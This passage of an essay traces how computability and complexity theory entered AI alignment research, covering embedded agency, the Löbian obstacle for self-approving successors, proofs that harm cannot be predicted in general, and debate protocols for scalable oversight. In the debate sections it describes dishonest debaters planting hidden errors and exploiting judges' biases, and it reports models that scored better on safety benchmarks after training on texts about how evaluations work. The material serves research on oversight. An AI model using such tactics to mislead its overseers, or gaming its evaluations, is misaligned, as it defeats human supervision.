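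His objection to steps 2 and 3 is more important, because it would stand even if step 4 were true. AI researchers need a system whose abilities fall within the human range, not a copy of a brain, and people get by with incomplete models of the world. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but Rapaport points out that a car only needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers do. Weather models cannot predict whether it will rain in London on a given day next year, but they can generate a year of realistic weather. Similarly, a machine can talk like a person without predicting what any particular person will say.

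Landgrebe and Smith also held that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, and that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Today's chatbots still make mistakes, but they respond appropriately in most conversations, on almost any subject. Rapaport was unimpressed by the chatbots of 2024, which he thought only seemed to reason and plan. He expected progress to come from combining them with older, logic-based programs. Since then, AI has produced long proofs that a computer can check line by line, which is hard to explain if the systems only seem to reason.

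### Agents that are part of their world

Some researchers who expected very capable machines also came to think it was a mistake to separate a mind from its surroundings. They were concerned with AIXI, the agent defined by Hutter's formula. AIXI is incomputable but considers only computable environments, so it cannot be part of any environment it reasons about. The formula therefore cannot represent damage to the agent's own hardware.

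Suppose that an agent using this formula can pull a lever that gives a reward of 1 but damages its processor, so that it chooses at random from then on. In each of the next ten rounds, it has to press one of two buttons. One gives a reward of 1, the other gives nothing, and the agent knows which is which. If the agent leaves the lever alone, it gets 10. If it pulls the lever, it gets 1 and then about 5, for a total of 6. But under the formula, future reward is calculated as if the agent will choose the best action in every later round, so the calculated total for pulling the lever is 11, and the agent pulls it. AIXI can consider a world in which the buttons stop working properly, which would have the same effect on its rewards, but it may have no evidence for such a world before it pulls the lever.

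Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed an alternative in 2012. In their model, the environment runs the agent. At each step the environment computes the agent's action and what the agent will be at the next step, so it can slow, alter or erase the agent. The designers choose only the agent's first program, which has a maximum length. The best program is the one with the best expected future, including everything that might happen to the program itself. An agent that pulled the lever would therefore score 6. The definition does not include a method for finding the best program.

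In 2019 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant described the wider problem, which they called embedded agency. They contrasted a video game player, who is outside the game and acts on it only through the controls, with an agent making choices in the real world. The real-world agent is smaller than the world and cannot hold a complete model of it. It has to consider what would happen if it acted differently, although its own decision process is part of what it is reasoning about. It can also change itself or build successors, and needs to know whether the result will still pursue its goals. Its own parts might also work against each other.

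These problems resemble the complaints of Dreyfus, Heylighen and Jaeger, but the work on them does not appear to derive from theirs. Orseau and Ring presented their measure as combining Legg's universal intelligence with Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality", which means finding the best program for a given computer. Demski and Garrabrant also started from AIXI. Bishop and Jaeger, by contrast, cite Dreyfus, and Jaeger draws on the biologist Francisco Varela, who helped found the study of embodied cognition.

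Dreyfus and Jaeger concluded that computers lack something intelligence requires. Demski and Garrabrant instead faulted the theory, because every real computer is already a physical object that can overheat, lose power or be switched off.

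## How did undecidability enter alignment research?

When *Singularity Hypotheses* came out in 2013, without the discussion of provable limits on self-improvement that Aubrey de Grey had wanted, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff were already studying whether a machine that acts only on proofs could ever approve a successor like itself. The difficulty they found comes from the same mathematics that Penrose had used to argue that machines cannot match people. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, however, expected machines to surpass people and wanted a proof that those machines would keep their goals. The problems surveyed in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) include the related question of how an agent can trust the successors it builds.

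### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky (2013) announced a draft of their paper. They had refined the work at two workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. A "tiling" agent approves a successor much like itself, with similar goals, and that successor approves another, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

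Suppose that an agent A takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal theory T, that the action is safe. ("Safe" can stand for whatever the designers want.) A is considering a successor B that follows the same rule with the same theory but finds proofs much faster. A can't check B's future actions one by one, because it isn't clever enough to work out what they will be. It has to approve B on general grounds:

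1. A reads B's program and proves that if B takes an action b, then T proves that b is safe.
2. To approve B, A needs to prove that if B takes b, then b is safe.
3. The missing link is "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe".

The missing link looks trivial, but T usually cannot prove it. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write $T \vdash S$ for "T proves S", and $\Box S$ for the sentence of arithmetic that expresses this fact inside T. Löb's theorem is that for every sentence $S$,

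$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box S \to S), \text{ then } T \vdash S.$$

So T can prove "if I prove S, then S is true" only when it already proves S. The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency:

1. Suppose that T proves "if T proves S, then S".
2. Let T′ be T with the extra axiom "S is false". By step 1, T′ proves that T does not prove S.
3. If T does not prove S, adding "S is false" to T causes no contradiction. T′ can follow this reasoning, so T′ proves its own consistency.
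4. Only an inconsistent theory does that. T′ is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves S.

A can therefore supply the missing link only for actions that it has proved safe itself, and knowing that B will check the others doesn't help. This is true even if B is an exact copy of A. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. It could also affect a Gödel machine that considers replacing its own proof searcher.

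In 1995, Chalmers had adapted Löb's result to argue against Penrose that a reasoner who is certain of her own soundness runs into contradiction whether or not she is a program. If he was right, people face the same obstacle as machines, so it is no sign that machines are inferior. People manage to reason anyway because they don't demand a proof that their future reasoning will be correct.

### Weaker successors and other ways round

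One workaround is to give each successor a slightly weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, and let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the axiom "if $T_0$ proves $S$, then $S$" for every sentence $S$. $T_2$ is built from $T_1$ in the same way, and so on. No theory in the sequence has these axioms about its own proofs, so Löb's theorem does not apply. An agent that uses $T_5$ can approve one that uses $T_4$, which can approve one that uses $T_3$, but an agent that uses $T_0$ cannot approve any successor of this kind.

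The agent can therefore rewrite itself only a limited number of times. If it starts with $T_{1,000,000}$ and rewrites itself a thousand times a second, it runs out in about 17 minutes. The designers could start from $10^{100}$ instead, which is just as easy to write down, so the limit may not matter in practice. It is stranger that each successor has to reason with a weaker logic than the agent that built it, and that an agent still can't approve an exact copy of itself, which ought to be the easiest successor to trust.

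*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a forum post, uses a small game to show what another solution might look like. A program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts some other program Y as its successor. X is a "winner" if it answers yes to chocolate, and so does every program it accepts, every program those accept, and so on. X can find out whether any given statement has a proof from the standard axioms of arithmetic.

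Suppose first that X accepts Y only if there is a proof in arithmetic that Y is a winner. X then rejects a copy of itself. A proof in arithmetic that X is a winner would have to show that arithmetic never proves a chocolate-refusing program to be a winner, which amounts to proving the consistency of arithmetic within arithmetic.

Under a revised rule, X accepts Y if arithmetic proves that Y answers yes to chocolate and accepts no program that X would reject. X accepts a copy of itself, since the copy accepts nothing that X rejects. If arithmetic is sound, all of X's descendants will answer yes to chocolate. But X never proves that it is a winner, so its designers have to rely on their confidence in arithmetic.

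A drawback of the new rule is that X's descendants can never improve their logic, because a successor with stronger axioms might accept programs that X rejects. In a comment on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* (So8res, 2013), a reader suggested a similar restriction and asked whether this drawback was too severe. It may not be, because a machine can get much better at finding proofs without adding axioms.

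MIRI's researchers found more general solutions of this sort. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares 2014) builds on a proof by Soares and Benja Fallenstein that certain agents can approve similar successors if they can prove some basic facts about their environment. Soares showed that causal graphs with the right structure are one suitable kind of environment. A causal graph is a diagram of which events influence which.

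Löb's theorem can also be useful. It shows how two programs can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Each program can read the other's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. They cooperate even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Let $S$ be "both programs cooperate". If $S$ had a proof, each program would find that the other cooperates and would cooperate too, so $S$ would be true. The programs' theory can prove this conditional statement, so by Löb's theorem it proves $S$, and the programs cooperate. Critch (2016) proved a version of the theorem for programs that, like real ones, can search only a limited number of proofs. Two programs can cooperate this way even if they are written quite differently.

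### Logical induction and the programme today

Real agents also have to act on mathematical claims that they haven't proved. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, describes a way to give such claims probabilities that improve with more computation. As in a betting market, each statement's probability is the price of a contract that pays one dollar if the statement turns out to be true. The prices must prevent any trader with an efficient strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

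If the method kept charging 30 cents for contracts that pay $1 when statements such as "the billionth digit of π is 7" are true, a trader could sell one on each digit that the method had not yet calculated. About a tenth would pay out, so the trader would gain 20 cents per contract on average, and the total profit would grow without limit. The price must therefore settle near 10 cents for digits the method has not yet had time to calculate.

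A method of this kind learns to rely on its own later judgements. Roughly, supposing that it will later price a statement above 90 cents, it now values that statement at 90 cents or more. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because the method never has to prove that its later judgements are correct. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Relying on a later forecast is also easier than approving a later agent, because an agent's actions change the world.

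LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, a list of forum posts on the subject, includes "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard", from June 2018, and a preliminary attempt at a probabilistic version from two months later. Abram Demski left MIRI in 2024 and looked for funding and collaborators to continue the work. *Understanding Trust*, which he wrote with two co-authors in 2025, still treats Löb's theorem as a serious obstacle for agents that reason by logic alone, and sketches some basic results for agents that maximise expected utility. He also warned that a desirable property rarely carries over to successors by itself, so researchers usually have to study a whole agent design.

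MIRI now wants AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem, according to a statement quoted in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026). Meanwhile, companies use AI to help design its successors, and they test each new version instead of asking for proofs. The Löbian obstacle therefore does not slow them down, but they lack the guarantee that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were looking for.

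### A theorem about predicting harm

The halting problem entered alignment research separately from Wiedermann's work. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021, first posted in 2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used it to argue that nobody can reliably predict whether a superintelligence will harm people. Wiedermann had used uncomputability to argue that machines will never go far beyond human intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that machines might, and asked what we could know about them.

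Suppose that a program called Harm could take any program R and any input D, and always determine correctly whether running R on D would harm humans. Then we could solve the halting problem:

1. Take any Turing machine M and any input I.
2. Write a program that first runs M on I, with no connection to the outside world, and then carries out an action that harms humans.
3. This program harms humans if and only if M stops on I. If M runs for ever, the program never reaches the harmful action.
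4. Give the program to Harm without running it. Its answer tells us whether M stops on I.

No program can solve the halting problem, so Harm, a program that would decide whether any given program causes harm, cannot exist. To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program on any input and has at least one harmful action available. Both assumptions are reasonable. The researchers also assume an exact definition of harm, which nobody has. This makes the theorem stronger, because prediction would be impossible in general even with a perfect definition.

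The title of their paper claims more than they prove. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and "allows it otherwise", so the theorem rules out only a checker that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one. A more cautious checker could look for a proof of safety for one hour and block the program if it finds none. If its proofs are sound, it always gives an answer and never lets a harmful program through. It also blocks many harmless programs, but anyone worried about superintelligence would prefer that mistake to the opposite one.

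### What Rice's theorem covers

Alfonseca and colleagues add that we may not be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. They base this on a 1953 theorem by the mathematician Henry Rice, which they state as covering every property that some Turing machines have and others lack. Their statement is too broad, because Rice's theorem covers only properties of a program's behaviour, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. The theorem implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

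The proof resembles the one about harm. Choose a program q whose behaviour has the property, and assume that a program that never outputs anything lacks it. For any machine M and input I, build a program that first runs M on I and then behaves like q. It has the property exactly when M stops. (If the silent program has the property, choose a q that lacks it.)

Fox (2024) points out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that many properties of programs are not about behaviour in this sense. His example is the number of states in a Turing machine, which we can count. Running time is another such property. Two programs for a self-driving car might compute the same function, giving the same braking command for every camera image, but if one takes a millisecond and the other takes a minute, only the faster one is safe.

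| Property of a Turing machine | About behaviour only? | Can one procedure decide it for every machine? |
|---|---|---|
| It stops on every input | Yes | No |
| It never outputs "heater on" for a reading of 25° or above | Yes | No |
| It has exactly 20 states | No | Yes |
| It stops within 1,000 steps on every input | No | Yes |
| It eventually enters a certain state when started on a blank tape | No | No |

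The fourth property is decidable because the head can visit only about a thousand squares in a thousand steps, so there are finitely many starting positions to try.

Fox concludes that deciding whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent, contained or moral is not necessarily impossible. This correctly answers the argument from Rice's theorem, but a property can fall outside that theorem and still be undecidable, as the last row shows. Fox's criticism also doesn't affect the theorem about harm, because Alfonseca and colleagues proved it directly from the halting problem.

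Fox argues that quantum computers can simulate any physical system and that ordinary computers can simulate quantum computers, though sometimes exponentially more slowly. If so, any machine that obeys the known laws of physics is subject to the theorems of computability, however intelligent it is. Fox does not try to escape these theorems by supposing that intelligent machines might exceed the Turing Limit. Bringsjord would disagree with him, since he thinks people already do more than Turing machines can.

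### Checking one program instead of all of them

Even where Rice's theorem applies, it concerns a procedure that has to work for every program. Fox stresses that it leaves open whether we can establish the property for a particular one. For example, take this program for a heater:

1. Read the temperature.
2. If it is below 18°, output "heater on". Otherwise output "heater off".
3. Go back to step 1.

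The program runs forever and could receive infinitely many sequences of readings. We can still prove in one line that it never outputs "heater on" at 25° or above, because it gives that output only below 18°.

The method can also work when the program is too complicated to understand. Suppose a superintelligent program R decides when to heat the building, but its commands pass through a filter that changes "on" to "off" whenever the reading is 18° or above. If R can affect the heater only through the filter, we can prove the same safety property without knowing anything about R. This doesn't solve the problem of superintelligence, because a machine that talks to people or designs medicines can cause harm in ways that no simple filter would detect. But the difficulty there is describing harm and predicting events in the world, which would still be hard if the halting problem were solvable.

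Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would use a fully general programming language and take the state of the world as its input. Their point about inputs is stronger than their point about languages. C is a fully general language, yet in 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines written mostly in C, meets its specification. It helped that they had designed the kernel with verification in mind and could state exactly what it should do.

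Alfonseca and colleagues suggest that checking a superintelligence must be harder than deciding whether a small Turing machine is a busy beaver. They noted in 2021 that about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved, and the Busy Beaver Challenge resolved them all in 2024. No procedure can determine for every Turing machine whether it halts, but people and computers have determined this for all of the trillions of machines with five states.

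Some individual programs cannot be proved safe from the standard axioms of set theory, even if they are safe. One example is the 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in those axioms, modified to carry out a harmful action if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the modified program is harmless, but nobody can prove this from the axioms. A careful engineer would have no reason to build such a program. Undecidability therefore gives developers a reason to design systems that can be verified, but it is little help in predicting whether a particular system will be hard to verify.

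### Machines built to halt

One response to these theorems is to allow only machines that are certain to stop. G. A. Melo and three colleagues argued for this in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). According to Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), they reasoned that if a machine always stops and has finitely many possible inputs, one can in principle run it on all of them and see what it does.

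About a decade earlier, Hibbard had made a similar proposal in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*. He noted that current physics limits the information in the universe to about $10^{120}$ bits, and recommended defining agents and their environments without infinite sets. This allowed him to offer a consistent and complete theory for an agent to reason with, although Gödel's theorem rules out such a theory for ordinary arithmetic.

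Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can check any single finite system. He objects that no procedure can check a property across all possible finite systems, which follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. This is correct, but a developer needs to check only the systems she builds. His objection matters more if a system will keep changing into new ones.

A more practical objection is that today's language models already meet the condition. A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each word and can produce only a limited number of words, so it always stops. Yet nobody can prove that it will behave well. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 fragments. Building machines that halt removes the obstacle of undecidability, but developers still have too many prompts to check.

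### Can safety survive self-modification?

In June 2026, Gumbau Mezquita extended the argument from Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. In outline:

1. Some fixed rule turns each program into its next version.
2. Suppose that how the next version behaves depends only on how the present version behaves.
3. Then "the next version is safe exactly when this one is" describes the present version's behaviour.
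4. If this is true of some programs and false of others, Rice's theorem applies. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether its safety status will survive the next rewrite.

Step 2 is a strong assumption, since two programs that behave alike may rewrite themselves quite differently. The result is sound given that assumption. But he also claims that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. That repeats the mistake of inferring something about each system from a theorem about all of them. In the heating example, R could rewrite itself every day, with a new schedule each time. As long as R can't alter the filter, we can still prove that the system never turns on the heater at 25°, even though its behaviour keeps changing.

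Gumbau Mezquita also proves that for any finite set of test inputs, some program behaves correctly on those inputs and wrongly on all others. He thinks this limit applies to every verifier that finishes, reasoning that it can inspect only a limited amount of behaviour. But a verifier can also read the program, which is how a one-line proof covers infinitely many temperature readings.

His result is more relevant to neural networks, because people can't yet read them in this way and have to rely heavily on tests. In a related study that Großmann reports, Katharina Deckenbach and colleagues trained models further on texts describing how safety evaluations work, and the models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. A good score may therefore partly reflect knowledge of the tests.

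Another proposal is to have a second AI supervise the first. Gumbau Mezquita answers that the supervisor would need to be at least as powerful as the system it checks, so it would need its own supervisor, leading to an endless chain. But a supervisor can sometimes be weaker, because checking a proof can take much less ability than finding one. Coq, the program that checked the Busy Beaver Challenge's proof, could not have found that proof by itself. Gumbau Mezquita himself discusses a scheme in which an AI must attach a proof of safety to each action. The checker stays simple and fast, but the AI has to give up any safe action for which it can't find a short enough proof.

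### Guarantees and small risks

Großmann, a computer scientist in Kaiserslautern, drew a more careful conclusion in November 2026. He cites Alfonseca and colleagues, along with a 2026 result by Ayushi Agarwal that checking an alignment property over all inputs is undecidable for systems as general as a Turing machine. He says such results concern the worst case and don't make every system or property hard to verify. He thinks they still matter to anyone who wants a general guarantee, because such a guarantee has to cover rare and difficult cases.

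Alfonseca and colleagues had accepted that a very small error rate is the best one can hope for, and noted that people use unverified software every day without disaster. Großmann doubts that a small rate is good enough. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it a billion times a day, it fails a thousand times a day. If it can also copy itself, one failure may spread. How serious this is depends on the kind of failure, which has nothing to do with undecidability.

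Großmann also considers Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues to combine a model of the world, an exact statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves quantitative limits on the risk. He replies that any such guarantee is only as good as the world model and the definition of safety, and that human values differ between people and change over time, partly because of AI. As in the heater example, the main difficulty he identifies lies outside the theory of computation.

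Neither 2026 paper cites Lucas, Penrose, Bringsjord, McDermott or Wiedermann, nor do Alfonseca and colleagues. Gumbau Mezquita also doesn't cite Alfonseca's theorem or the work on the Löbian obstacle. In his introduction, Fox cites Good and Bostrom but refers readers to a 2023 survey for the views of sceptics. Alfonseca and colleagues provide the clearest link to the earlier debate by citing Roman Yampolskiy's contribution to the 2012 symposium on Chalmers's article, but Yampolskiy was writing about how to confine a superintelligence, not about whether one could exist. Alfonseca and colleagues also thank Scott Aaronson for comments that helped them put their work in context. Nothing in the citations suggests that these researchers took the theorems from the critics who had used them against superintelligence, and Gödel's, Turing's and Rice's results were available in textbooks.

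## What has complexity theory contributed to alignment?

McDermott treated the gap in difficulty between checking a solution and finding one as an obstacle to self-improving machines. Alignment researchers hope the same gap will help with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising machines more capable than their supervisors. If recognising good work is much easier than producing it, people could train an AI system on tasks they cannot do themselves. Complexity theorists had studied a mathematical version of this problem since the 1980s, asking which problems a weak but reliable computer can solve with help from powerful ones that may give false answers.

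### Debate before a weak judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other. Both answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one system, Alice, says Alaska while the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may never have thought about passports, but only has to assess Bob's last claim. The proposal depends on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

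To find out how much a judge could learn this way, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a polynomial-time program and let the debaters compute without limit. Alone, the program can answer the questions in P. With one AI system to show it solutions, it can answer those in NP. With two debaters and polynomially many turns, it can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. A program can reuse that memory for exponentially many steps, so PSPACE contains NP and is probably much larger.

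A typical PSPACE problem is to decide whether a formula with alternating "there is" (∃) and "for every" (∀) is true, when each variable can only be true or false. For example, Alice claims that this formula is true:

$$\exists x\, \forall y\, \exists z\; (x \lor y) \land (y \lor z) \land (\neg y \lor \neg z)$$

1. Alice chooses x, because the formula begins with "there is an x". She makes it true.
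2. Bob chooses y, because the formula has to hold for every y. He can pick either value.
3. Alice chooses z and makes it the opposite of y.
4. The judge puts in the three values and finds that all three clauses hold, so Alice wins.

If Alice had made x false, Bob could have made y false too, and the first clause would have failed. If the formula had begun ∃x ∃z ∀y instead, Alice would have had to choose z before seeing y. Bob could then always win by copying her choice of z, because one of the last two clauses fails whenever y and z are equal, so that formula is false. The judge looks at only one combination of values, however many variables a formula has.

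Irving and colleagues also give the example of counting prime numbers. Alice says there are 78,498 primes below a million, 41,538 in the lower half and 36,960 in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the counts for the two halves is wrong too. Bob says which one, Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. For primes with up to 100 digits, about 330 rounds would be enough. But an honest Alice would have to know the true total, and the best method Irving and colleagues mention would need about $10^{50}$ steps to compute it.

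In "AI Safety via Debate", Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei called their complexity results "analogies only" because they did not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. In their one experiment, two debaters took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a program that saw only six pixels in total, which raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

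### Errors that neither side can find

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano then tested debate with people as debaters and judges, using physics questions whose answers the judge did not know. They fixed several problems. For instance, when dishonest debaters exploited ambiguous words, Barnes and Christiano allowed questions to a copy of the debater that had not seen the rest of the argument. But *Debate update* (2020) describes a problem they could not fix. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could find.

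The debater chooses many subclaims that are probably true if the debater's answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong, roughly half of the subclaims are false, which gives the debater many false statements to argue from, but neither the debater nor the opponent knows which ones they are.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She picks a number X and says that there is no factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but he can't tell which. If he always could, he could find the factors by repeatedly halving the range. Alice can then argue that Bob would point to an error if there were one. Bob might persuade the judge that finding factors is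 much harder than testing whether a number is prime, so Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would work. In the physics debates, however, they saw no easy way to tell such arguments from honest ones.

The PSPACE theorem does not cover this case because it assumes the honest debater can compute anything. Barnes and Christiano write that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can use randomness. Debate then helps the judge little more than a single system presenting a complete proof would.

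### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided hidden errors by making one debater write everything down. In the simplest version:

1. Alice carries out the task and writes out every step. Wherever the task calls for human judgement, she writes the answer that she expects a person to give.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
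3. The judge checks only that step.

Bob can find any mistake Alice has made by checking her steps, which takes about as long as the task itself, and if she has made none, he has no error to point out. The honest debater therefore wins with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is, so a rater could judge a very long contract by reading a few sentences.

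Complexity theorists had already proved, in the famous result IP = PSPACE, that a weak computer can check any PSPACE computation by questioning a single powerful one. This method fails when the computation depends on a black box, such as human judgement, whose code nobody has. Having two debaters compete solves this problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since extended some of the single-machine methods to computations that depend on a black box.

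Brown-Cohen and his co-authors also allow for people who disagree. In a review of research on caffeine and learning, Alice might leave out a study and estimate that three in four raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks raters and compares their answers with Alice's estimate. Let K be the largest possible ratio of the change in the probability of reaching a given conclusion to the small change in the raters' answers that caused it. The judge then needs a number of answers proportional to K². That number does not depend on the length of the task, but with the constants printed in the paper, it is roughly 20 million even when K is 1.

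The theorem assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, that those judgements are right on average, and that someone can write the whole argument as steps a person could check. The last assumption excludes a lot, because, as Barnes and Christiano had pointed out, experts who rely on experience and intuition are often justified in being 90% confident of something even though they could never write out such an argument for it.

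Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if the debaters are again all-powerful, the judge needs to read at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits for a computation with $s$ elementary steps. For a million steps that is 23 bits, of which 20 give the position of the disputed step and three describe it. They also prove that if the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the input, the judge must read at least about $\log_2 n$ bits. Raising this minimum even slightly, to $\log_2 n + 6$ for some problem in NP, would show that the problem needs circuits of at least $8n$ components. The best such result so far is about $5n$, so this question about supervising AI is connected to an old and difficult problem in complexity theory.

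### Betting on the steps

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to arguments too large to write out. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, now estimates the probability of each one instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She gains if she is right and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to the size of his error.

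Suppose that Alice divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains the smallest factor. Bob says that exactly one of the ten claims is false, but that he cannot tell which, so he gives each a probability of 90%. Alice cannot tell either. If she picks one at random and calls his estimate too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the remaining time:

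$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Alice's hidden error no longer helps her on average. In the full protocol, the debaters repeat this for $d$ rounds, each time breaking down the subclaim Alice picked, and a human judges the last one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about this protocol. An honest prover earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average against any estimator, provided that she can answer every subclaim correctly and that her argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. They also prove that for any prover, honest or not, some estimator who uses only moderately more computation can hold her average reward to

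$$\frac{\text{share of questions she answers correctly}}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where η is a small number that shrinks as the estimator does more work. A prover who lies half the time therefore earns about half as much as an honest one. This second guarantee does not need stability, so an unstable argument may lead the protocol to reject a truth, but does not make lying pay.

The value of ρ depends on the kind of argument. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a few bad studies do not change the majority, and ρ is 4. In a ten-step mathematical proof, any mistake invalidates the proof, and ρ is 10. Training needs on the order of $\rho^d$ debates to give a useful signal, where $d$ is the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates for the drug and 100,000 for the proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims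 in Lean and reserve this protocol for arguments that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem of the paper's first version. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and joined as coauthors for the July 2026 version.

### Debates between real models

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that current models can sustain only a couple of turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy drops sharply, while people can continue for hours. The PSPACE theorem requires many turns, so experiments with today's models hardly test it.

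*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judges' answers before and after short debates. Human judges improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. They also seemed to do better on related topics afterwards, but that difference could easily be chance. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. Both changes are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, one on each side. Both models were also right so often before the debate that it had little room to help.

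*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helps when a weaker model has to reward a stronger one. It also summarises a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate worked best for a given difference in strength. But every method, including debate, succeeded less often as the supervised system got stronger. In the theorems, by contrast, the judge can stay weak however powerful the debaters become.

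One likely reason is that real judges make systematic mistakes. The theorems allow for random disagreement between raters, but not for a bias that all of them share. Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit such biases, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026*.

Training also has to find the right strategies. The theorem about provers and estimators shows that a good estimator exists, but the proof's procedure for constructing one requires the true answers, so nobody can run it. Ordinary training might produce such an estimator or a worse one. Irving, who co-wrote that paper, still said in the interview that researchers have no good solution to hidden errors. He also said that no oversight method now in use provably works at scale, even in a simplified mathematical model.

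### How many messages does agreement take?

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asked how long people and AI systems would have to communicate before they agreed about their tasks. In his model, a task can be in any of D states, and each agent estimates a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the state, such as how good the outcome will be. The agents agree if, with probability above 1 − δ, their estimates differ by at most ε.

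Aaronson had answered a similar question for two agents who start with the same beliefs about how likely each state is. They need about $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages, ignoring constants, however many states there are. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is about a thousand. Nayebi dropped the assumption of shared beliefs, because an AI system and a person may not have them. For one task and two agents, his bound is about

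$$D + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

The second term is now 10,000, which is still manageable. But a task described by 100 yes-or-no facts has $2^{100}$ states, so D is about $10^{30}$. Nayebi concludes that alignment can be impractically slow even between rational, cooperative agents with unlimited computing power, and that noisy messages or limits on computation make it exponentially slower.

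That conclusion is too strong for the term D, which comes from an upper bound. The bound shows that one procedure finishes within that time, but a faster one may exist. Nayebi also announces a lower bound, which applies to every procedure, but it concerns the number of tasks and agents. If either number is exponentially large, no procedure is fast. This is less worrying, because nobody needs to discuss every task separately if an AI system can generalise between tasks. His upper bound also stays the same even when the agents start with similar beliefs, as people and a model trained on their writing presumably do.

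Agreement is also different from alignment, because an AI system could estimate perfectly how good people would find each outcome and still pursue something else. Nayebi's result is most useful as a warning against trying to align a system on everything at once, and he looks for ways to avoid having to cover the full range of tasks.

### Theorists who changed fields

Aaronson had known about the people who worried about AI since around 2005 but did not get involved, because he did not see what anyone could usefully do. In June 2022 he announced in *OpenAI!* that he would spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, and he ended up staying for two years.

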